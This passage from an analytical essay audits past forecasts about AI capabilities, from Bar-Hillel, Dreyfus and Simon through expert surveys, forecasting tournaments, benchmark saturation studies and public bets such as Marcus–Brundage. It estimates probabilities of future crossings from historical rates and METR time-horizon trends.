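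In 1960 Bar-Hillel warned of an "80% fallacy" among translation researchers who had resolved most of the ambiguous words in a sentence and thought they were nearly done. He expected the remaining 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, with a few percent beyond reach altogether. Machine translation took 56 years to approach professional quality and seven more to match it, if one accepts the 2025 scores. For the ten claims with different crossing dates on the lenient and strict readings, the median gap is six and a half years. That median again covers only settled cases, so it excludes seven claims that have a lenient date but are still open on the strict reading. One of these is Hofstadter's claim about music, where the gap has already reached 29 years.

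### How long benchmarks last

Researchers have studied the lifetimes of AI benchmarks much more than those of skeptics' claims, and they report far shorter times. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that machines used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but by 2021 routinely did so within a few years. Its example is GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators had described as beyond the methods of the time. GLUE was saturated within a year, meaning the best scores were too high for the test to remain useful. *Dynatask* (2022) contrasts early image and speech benchmarks, which took several years to saturate, with language benchmarks that took about one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual lifetime at years or even months. A speaker on Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* thought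 that most last for months and very good ones for a year or two.

The figures vary with the definition. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) measures how long a benchmark remained useful for telling good models apart, rather than when a model first matched people. It gives GLUE about two years instead of one, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects) about four, and SWE-bench Verified (a set of software repairs) probably two.

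Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, show how far apart the two can be. They calculated an index from the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. Suppose that people score 80% on a test of 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 85%. All five models beat people, but with the uncertainty formula in the study the gap is 2.4 times the uncertainty, and the index is

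exp(−2.4²) ≈ 0.003,

on a scale where 0.7 counts as high saturation. A threshold set at human level would be long gone, while the benchmark would still be in good health. ARC is a real case of this kind: the study lists it as unsaturated, although o3 had passed the 85% mark in 2024.

By this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% for those less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly half of the old benchmarks could therefore still separate the best models, which is hard to reconcile with lifetimes of a few months. This is partly because Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that developers still used, and people tend to stop using a test once it is no longer informative.

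*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022), an older and much larger survey, has the opposite gap. It covers 3,765 benchmarks, but only about half had results from three or more dates. The rest fell out of use before anyone could tell how long they would have lasted. Since people may abandon a test because it is too hard or too easy, these benchmarks can't simply be treated as censored in a Kaplan–Meier analysis. Among the 1,079 score histories long enough to classify, 460 rose steadily, 378 leveled off early and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump. The last group, 22% of the total, most resembles computer Go, where decades of weak programs preceded AlphaGo.

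The robot benchmarks are few enough to work through by hand. Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best program should succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. One set of tasks was saturated on release and so, like two of Dreyfus's lenient entries, was never a threshold. Four others lasted 7, 12, 16 and 21 months, where the 12 is an upper limit. The newest, RoboDojo, was still open after four months, and Yang and colleagues expect it to last until about September 2027. RoboDojo leaves the calculation before the first crossing, so

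S(12 months) = 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5,

and the median lifetime is a year.

That is a small fraction of the 18 or 56 years for skeptics' thresholds. Most of the difference probably comes from how people choose the two kinds of test. A benchmark is useful only if present systems can do some of it, and engineers then work to raise the score. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus named tasks that nobody knew how to begin. In the table, the cat and dog photographs, the Winograd schemas and ARC most resemble benchmarks, with fixed questions and an answer key, and they lasted between one and eight years.

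*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) observes that when machines pass an expert baseline, they do so quickly and the result is not reversed, but it also warns that benchmark performance is not the same as capability. A simulated robotics benchmark can count as saturated even if half the attempts at a task fail, whereas Wozniak's test requires a robot to find a real mug in a real kitchen. The table should therefore include the test's 19 years without a dated success, regardless of results on RoboDojo.

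## How optimists and surveyed experts did over the same period

An auditor should also grade other sources of forecasts, because showing that skeptics were often wrong doesn't show whom to believe instead. When a capability arrives decades later than optimists predicted, both they and the skeptics can be wrong. Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, Dreyfus thought digital computers could make only a little progress, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Dreyfus was wrong about how good chess computers would eventually become, but he was the better guide for most of the wait. A forecaster who predicted every January from 1966 to 1997 that a computer wouldn't win that year would have been right 31 times out of 32.

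### Simon's predictions

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon had presented them to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the ten years ended in November 1967.

| Prediction | By 1967 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Missed | Beat the champion in 1997 |
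| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Missed | 1996 on a lenient reading, 2026 on a stricter one |
| A computer writes music in which critics find considerable aesthetic value | Missed | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | Missed | Still not so |

Simon allowed 10 years for his chess prediction to come true, and it took 39 and a half, about four times as long. Piet Hut allowed a century for Go, which took less than a fifth of that time.

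The lenient date for the theorem is 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. The stricter date requires a problem as prominent as the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. People posed both problems, so a coder who stresses the word "discovers" could reject both dates. For music, an audience rather than critics judged the 1997 concert with David Cope's program.

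An auditor again needs the original text to judge the prediction about psychology. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) has it say that theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Almost any theory in psychology would meet that description. The original sentence continues "about the characteristics of computer programs", which makes the prediction specific enough to test, and it proved false.

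Simon had some evidence. He and his colleagues had a program that found proofs in logic, and others had programs that played fair checkers or composed music. But he warned his audience that such examples were still very few. Armstrong and colleagues looked at the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. They argued that its expert organizers should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, by any reasonable measure available at the time, but turned out to be much less so.

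Simon's 1960 statement that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" is harder to score. In the context that Muehlhauser restored, Simon argues from comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or clean two floors in an hour, and a person can write one report or clean one floor. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up five reports for each floor it cleans, while the person gives up only one, so the person should clean.

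That argument changes Simon's forecast for jobs but hardly softens his claim about capability. He wrote that machines would be technologically able to do all the work, and in 1980 they plainly were not. His economic forecast did better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the 1960 essay's predictions held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in solving problems flexibly, using their senses and hands, and walking wherever they were needed. In 2026, his prediction about hands and legs still looks good, but the one about problem solving looks weaker than it did to Langlois.

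Other optimists revised their dates as those dates approached. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive development in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970, as Muehlhauser records, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date. Each guess was for a date between 15 and 25 years away when he made it, a range that later became notorious.

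### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested that suspicion on a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser later criticized the collection's narrow sources. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no better than the non-experts'.

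The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further reasons. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and two others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

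A resemblance between failed predictions and later ones is also weak evidence that the later ones will fail. By 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed, so the failed predictions overrepresent people who gave near dates.

Armstrong sorted the predictions again, and Grace published the result, which still shows some of the twenty-year pattern. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for people working on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The 10-to-25-year range is wider than the original one, and the groups are small.

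AGI researchers and other AI researchers also differ in how soon they expect AI. In a cleaned version of the data, AI Impacts (2015), a research project that Grace led, found that the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. One group had only 13 people and the other had 16. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either group knows more.

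Survey respondents predicted dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements, although about half of the surveys AI Impacts examined showed no clear difference. People with exciting views have more reason to publish them. The same selection effect makes the skeptics whose claims are still on record look rash. Surveys reduce it by including people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

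### What surveyed experts expected

The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Most were far more cautious than Simon or Good, but 59% still wrongly expected such machines by 2022.

Katja Grace's 2016 survey is much more useful because it asked about specific tasks. She got answers from 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The survey listed 32 milestones and counted each as feasible once a well-funded laboratory could build a system for it within a year. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

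Rethink Priorities, a research organization, graded the median answers in February 2023 with the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities was. For each forecast one takes

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and then averages the results. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time always gets 0.25.

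Rethink Priorities judged that ten milestones had been reached, while the experts had expected about nine. It counted 5.5 years from the survey, which left a year for building the system. It rounded each forecast down to the highest probability whose forecast date had passed, with a minimum of 10%.

| Forecast | Outcome | Milestones | Penalty each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not reached | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
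| 10% | Reached | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50% | Either | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | Reached | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21.

The score was originally 0.19. Rethink Priorities changed two verdicts after a reader questioned them, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the video game StarCraft but could explain its moves in a game. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because the penalty for a 50% forecast is 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. The score changed only because the penalty on the milestone for explaining moves rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

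The experts' score of 0.21 is only about as good as that of someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that was in fact reached. The experts had a good idea of how many milestones would be reached, which is an achievement, but their knowledge of which ones did little to improve the score. They did have some such knowledge, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Rethink Priorities shuffled the forecasts among the milestones. It also worsened to 0.26 when all the dates were made 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 when they were brought closer by the same factor.

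In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander graded the same survey by comparing dates. He accepted the ten milestones on Rethink Priorities' list and added a good high school history essay. If Rethink Priorities had counted the essay, its score would have been 0.24, so two close calls can move the experts from fairly good to barely better than a coin flip. By Alexander's count, the experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one milestone they had thought 90% likely failed to happen in time, which was a program beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

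### The later surveys

Alexander would have been in awe of the experts if Grace hadn't repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. The wording was the same and about 740 researchers answered, most of them new. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker to arrive in 2027, although one had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

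Alexander's count of nine forecasts that were too late is probably low. When he graded the 2016 survey, he treated transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as done, but when he graded the 2022 survey, he marked both as not done. Marking them as done in both surveys would add two forecasts to the count.

He suggested that the 2016 experts had been lucky, because people may pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the median forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if experts had kept giving the same number, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The 2016 answers also support him, since the median time to a 50% chance was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. It is hard to believe that assembling any Lego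 set, writing a top-40 song and working out the physics of a virtual world were equally far off.

The experts' forecasts also depended on how Grace worded the question. In her 2016 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but the median for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2138.

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The respondents' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. They also gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work. Coding agents can now do the two software tasks, so the forecasts for those tasks were, if anything, too late.

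The 2016 survey's largest errors became clear only after both graders had finished. Its respondents expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human score was 90. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and gave it a 10% chance of doing so by 2026. On a lenient reading AI has now done this, although the milestone also required it to come up with the theorems. The 2022 survey had looked worse in 2023, but its respondents were much closer on mathematics, predicting 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for the theorems.

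### Tournaments and yearly forecasts

AI researchers may know their field without being good at forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups forecast scores on three AI benchmarks and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the institute reported the probabilities each group had given to the actual results.

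| Question | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the Brier penalty is (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible. Their median dates for the gold medal were 2035 and 2030, respectively. The superforecasters had the best general forecasting records, but they did worse than the experts on all four questions. Four questions make a small sample, and the errors on all of them come from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

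Results from Metaculus, the forecasting site, also suggest that AI is hard to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical baseline on both the AI questions and the others, but by about 30% less on AI. This may be because its users chose harder questions about AI.

The most recent record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review whose writers make about ten predictions for the coming year and grade them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Of the latest ten, graded in 2026, only two were hits and five were partly right. The partial verdicts deserve some suspicion because the writers grade themselves. They attribute most of their misses to timing. In 2018, for instance, they predicted that access to Asian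 chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but it took about four.

### An audit of a recent skeptic

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is among the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). He found that the forecasts whose outcomes were known were generally wrong, as was the reasoning behind them.

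Many of the items concern business. In 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. He thought Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also saw no realistic buyer for the company behind the coding tool Cursor, but it then sold for $60 billion. These are real errors, but they provide little evidence about what machines can do, because a company's financial results can differ from the quality of its technology.

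Other items do concern capability. Zitron argued in 2024 that models could not make fewer factual errors, which would have capped their performance at that year's level. Luu also marks as wrong a claim about models running out of training data. Neither claim specifies a task, so they aren't threshold claims, but several large improvements since then have refuted both.

Luu's method has weaknesses. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the articles it linked to and dropped the predictions that nobody could test. He had no blind second coder, is openly contemptuous of Zitron's reasoning, and expects his own article to contain mistakes. But he left out one prediction that others had scored as a failure, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. It came true, but Luu considered it close to a tautology, since a company that loses money has few other options.

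Luu is no more lenient with optimists. He had earlier checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong. He rated 7% of Kurzweil's predictions correct, while Kurzweil's own assessment rated 86% of the same predictions correct. Because graders can differ this much, percentages from different auditors shouldn't be compared.

### How the errors differed

The early optimists typically erred by extrapolating from a first success. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, quoted by Muehlhauser, called this the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple system that works is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine. Simon had a program that proved elementary theorems and expected a machine to prove an important new theorem within a decade. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel made nearly the reverse mistake when they took the failures of early programs as evidence about every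 program that might follow. The optimists' errors came to light first because the dates they had predicted passed in the 1960s and 1970s, while most of the skeptics' errors became clear only when machines succeeded.

Surveyed researchers avoided both extremes, but they predicted the order of events poorly. According to Rethink Priorities, by early 2023 AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The tournament's superforecasters expected too little progress on all four questions, even though each benchmark already had a published score. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to master Angry Birds by about 2020 and to prove theorems worthy of top journals by about 2066. Machines were still losing to the best Angry Birds players in mid-2023, but they proved such theorems four decades earlier than expected.

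## How much weight to give a skeptical threshold today

Someone who reads today that AI won't matter to law firms until it can write a brief a senior partner would sign has to estimate how likely machines are to do that by some date. How likely the law firms are to change if it happens is a separate estimate, and people often run the two together. Someone who is sure the briefs are coming becomes sure that firms will stop hiring, or someone who doubts the hiring story starts to doubt the briefs. With X for the crossing and C for the stated consequence, the chance of getting both is

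P(X) × P(C | X).

If the briefs have an 80% chance of arriving, and hiring has a 25% chance of changing if they do, the chance of both is 20%. A person can therefore be enthusiastic about X (the briefs) and skeptical about C (the change in hiring) without contradiction.

We also have to decide how far to move either number because a skeptic picked X. Some enthusiasts treat a skeptic's "never" as a sign that AI will soon be able to do the task, and some skeptics treat it as expert testimony that the wait will be long.

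### From a crossing rate to a probability

The forecaster begins by choosing a comparison class, meaning a set of past claims that resemble the new one. If machines crossed the claims in that class at a steady rate r, the chance of a crossing within t years is

1 − e^(−rt).

Since 2012, AI has met skeptics' thresholds at a rate of 12.5% a year on lenient readings and 6.0% on strict ones. At those rates, a new threshold has a 46% chance of being met within five years on a lenient reading and a 26% chance on a strict one.

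The next step is to adjust for domain. Splitting the record since 2012 gives very different rates for physical and other work.

| Kind of task | Lenient crossings | Strict crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, coffee in a strange kitchen, ordinary jobs | 2 in 44 years (4.5% a year) | 0 in 48 years (about 1% a year) |
| Everything else | 13 in 76 years (17.1% a year) | 13 in 168 years (7.7% a year) |

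A rate of zero would imply that future crossings are impossible, so the rate in the top right cell is based on half a crossing, which is a common convention.

Present performance matters even more. The claims in the audit mostly concerned tasks that machines could hardly begin. If a system already does the new task 60% of the time, benchmarks are a closer comparison, and some benchmarks last about a year. A median lifetime of m years corresponds to a rate of ln 2 / m, so a median of one year gives r = 0.69, several times any rate in the table. The forecaster should then repeat the calculation with other defensible reference classes and publish the range.

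As for the skeptic's choice of X, Katja Grace's 2016 survey supplies a rough control group. It listed 32 milestones that nobody had chosen as tests of whether AI was real, and machines had reached ten of them by February 2023, about 6.7 years later. Turning the formula around gives

−ln(22/32) / 6.7 = 5.6% a year.

From 2012 to the start of 2022, machines crossed skeptics' thresholds at 6.2% a year on lenient readings (6 crossings in 97 threshold-years) and 3.8% on strict ones (6 in 158). The periods and kinds of task don't match exactly, but nothing here suggests that machines master a task much sooner or later because a skeptic singled it out. A skeptic's choice of task mainly shows that machines can't do it yet, which the forecaster has already taken into account. The skeptic's reasons can still be informative, and the forecaster should check them separately.

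A skeptic's choice of X as a threshold is even weaker evidence that C will follow once a system achieves X. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but general intelligence did not follow. Estimating P(C | X) requires an argument about how X would bring about C.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks for a bet. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

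If Brundage wins the bet, Gary Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has promised to donate his sum whatever happens, so only the choice of charity is at stake. If only the loser donated, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even. They ask readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from these odds.

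A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will judge the bet, with broad discretion. A task counts if it is technically feasible with modest resources, even if nobody has bothered to do it. The suggested limits are a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This rule avoids the problem in Kapor's bet with Kurzweil, where a capable machine might lose because nobody enters it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

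The right-hand column below is a judgment about early December 2026, since the panel has not ruled.

| Task | Standing |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarize it accurately | Probably close |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | Probably met |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Close on facts, doubtful on prose |
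| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Close |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | Open |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Open |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Disputed |
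| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close |

The evidence is strongest for games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took only six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's set of small games without instructions. The model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Both results are for particular games, while Marcus's threshold covers "almost any" game.

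Code is harder to judge. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far longer than 10,000 lines, and Lean checked every step, but a shopkeeper who wants inventory software has no such checker.

The mathematics task also has a strict pass mark. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that rely on existing formal libraries, perhaps with a little further reading, but a system must succeed on all 20 papers. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

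Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. Books, screenplays and discoveries are three of the tasks, so he needs machines to do at least one of them even if they do everything else. Each of the three has a 17% chance of being done in the remaining 13 months at the lenient rate for non-physical tasks, or 8% at the strict rate. If the tasks are independent, his chance of winning is as follows.

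| Assumption about books, screenplays and discoveries | Other seven at 80% each | Other seven at 90% each | Other seven certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rate for all three | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| Lenient rate for all three | 12% | 23% | 42% |
| Strict rate for the two kinds of writing, 50% for discoveries | 15% | 31% | 58% |

The bottom row allows for the chance that judges would accept something like the Riemann proof, though they could object that it was mathematics rather than science, or that Alpöge steered the search.

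Independence is the weakest assumption, because one improvement in reliability or one lenient panel would help with many tasks at once. If the other seven tasks had a 90% chance of all succeeding together, the 23% in the middle row would become 38%. An estimate of about one in five seems reasonable, and anything from 5% to 40% is defensible. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

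A win for Marcus, which requires AI to fail, would be much weaker evidence about whether AI has humanlike general intelligence than a win for Brundage. A reader of the original announcement remarked that few people can write a Pulitzer-caliber book, so a system could be as general as a person and still fail. Papert's complaint about holding machines to superhuman standards applies to three of the ten tasks. If AI would pass with probability 0.3 if it had humanlike general intelligence and 0.02 if it didn't, passing would multiply the odds that it has such intelligence by 0.3 / 0.02 = 15, while failing would multiply them by 0.7 / 0.98, or about 0.71.

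### The growth bet

The bet between Moll and MacAskill uses an economic consequence as its threshold. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets that threshold at a 15% rise in US real output per person within a year, by the last quarter of 2033. MacAskill staked $10,000 on that happening, against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took MacAskill's side for $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho put up $100,000 against each of them. At these four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning.

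The bet compares output per person with the highest quarter recorded at least a year earlier. Say output per person peaks at 100, falls to 90 in a recession and climbs to 104 a year later. It has grown by almost 16% in a year but is only 4% above the old peak, so Moll's side has not lost. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics come to count AI systems. The bet settles as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties rely on the government's third estimate for that quarter.

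No quarter has come close to 15% growth in output per person. The usual rate is about 2% a year, so reaching 15% would take nearly three doublings of that rate in seven years.

This case is very sensitive to the comparison class.

| Comparison class | Rate per year | Chance by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' thresholds since 2012, lenient | 12.5% | 59% |
| Skeptics' thresholds since 2012, strict | 6.0% | 35% |
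| US growth since 1929, with the war boom of the early 1940s as one crossing | 1.0% | 7% |
| US growth since 1947, with no crossing counted as half | 0.6% | 4% |

The history of growth is the better starting point because none of the crossings in the audit was an economic one. But it describes an economy without capable AI, so the forecaster has to add the effect of AI explicitly. Someone who gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do most work early enough to matter needs

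0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

for the chance that such growth follows in time. Nordhaus's point about poor substitutes, and the years that companies take to reorganize, make 40% look high. Believers can reply that machines able to do AI research would shorten those delays. On this evidence a figure below 20% seems more reasonable, though someone who expects such machines by 2029 could fairly take the other side.

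The bet's terms don't require AI to cause the growth. Another war economy like that of the early 1940s, when output per person rose by more than 15% a year, could win it for MacAskill. This is unlikely, but it would make the result useless as evidence about AI.

### Trying the method on claims from 2022

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett, who had posted the Metaculus question about the Turing test, and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that AI progress would be slow. They would win if no more than one of seven things happened before 1 January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists them:

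- more than 80% on every subject in the exam benchmark MMLU
- more than 90% on the contest problems in MATH, without a calculator
- more than 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using more than 10³⁰ operations or a billion dollars' worth of hardware
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking any
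- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They also offered to split the wager into a series of two-year contracts, because people have little incentive to bet on distant dates.

Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a sample of MATH problems in 2024, and two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A strict coder could reject the olympiad result if it had to meet the terms of the original IMO Grand Challenge, which called for machine-checkable proofs. But both men had conceded by the end of 2023, so this objection doesn't change the outcome.

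A fair trial of the method can use only the crossing rates known at the start of 2022. The lenient rate of 6.2% gives each milestone a 21% chance over three and three-quarter years. The chance of no more than one success in seven is then

0.79⁷ + 7 × 0.21 × 0.79⁶ ≈ 55%.

The strict rate of 3.8% gives 76%, so the method would have wrongly favored Barnett and Besiroglu. The later lenient rate of 12.5% gives about 19%, but nobody had that figure in 2022.

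Barnett wrote that his timelines had simply been too long, and that he had not noticed that past benchmark trends implied he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. In other words, he had not adjusted for present performance. The same adjustment would have helped with the physical milestones, since no robot was close to doing the dishes at human speed.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object.

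At 6.2% a year, the chance of crossing the threshold within those 14 months was about 7%. Present performance was again the better guide, since the original GPT-3 had already got 45% of Davis and Marcus's everyday reasoning tests right. A defender of LeCun could object that the transcript of his remark was itself a text that explained the answer. New questions about a tray on a trolley or a cup on a closing drawer would address that objection, but would not settle his wider doubt about whether text alone can produce the understanding a robot needs.

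Two famous misses can't show how often the method fails. Brooks's 2018 predictions about household robots held, as the low crossing rate for physical tasks would have suggested. The crossing rate should be only a weak starting point when someone has measured how well machines already do the task.

### The case for discounting skeptics

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best such measurements for software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which has roughly the form

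P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h / H)^b),

where h is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's time horizon. At h = H the model succeeds half the time. H measures difficulty rather than how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that trend continues, the number of months until models have an even chance at a task of h hours is

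3.6 × log₂(h / 27).

AI is nine or ten months away from doing tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours), and less than two years away from tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). So a skeptic who names a well-specified software project as a threshold today should not expect it to last for decades, as Bar-Hillel's thresholds did, and the constant rate in the audit's formula would be much too slow.

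*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain, because an error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the quoted doubling time, that is a bit over four months of progress, which would matter little to a forecast for 2033 but a good deal to one for 2027.

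*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the earlier growth therefore took relatively little improvement in AI. This doesn't apply to the most recent growth, which was in horizons above 30 minutes.

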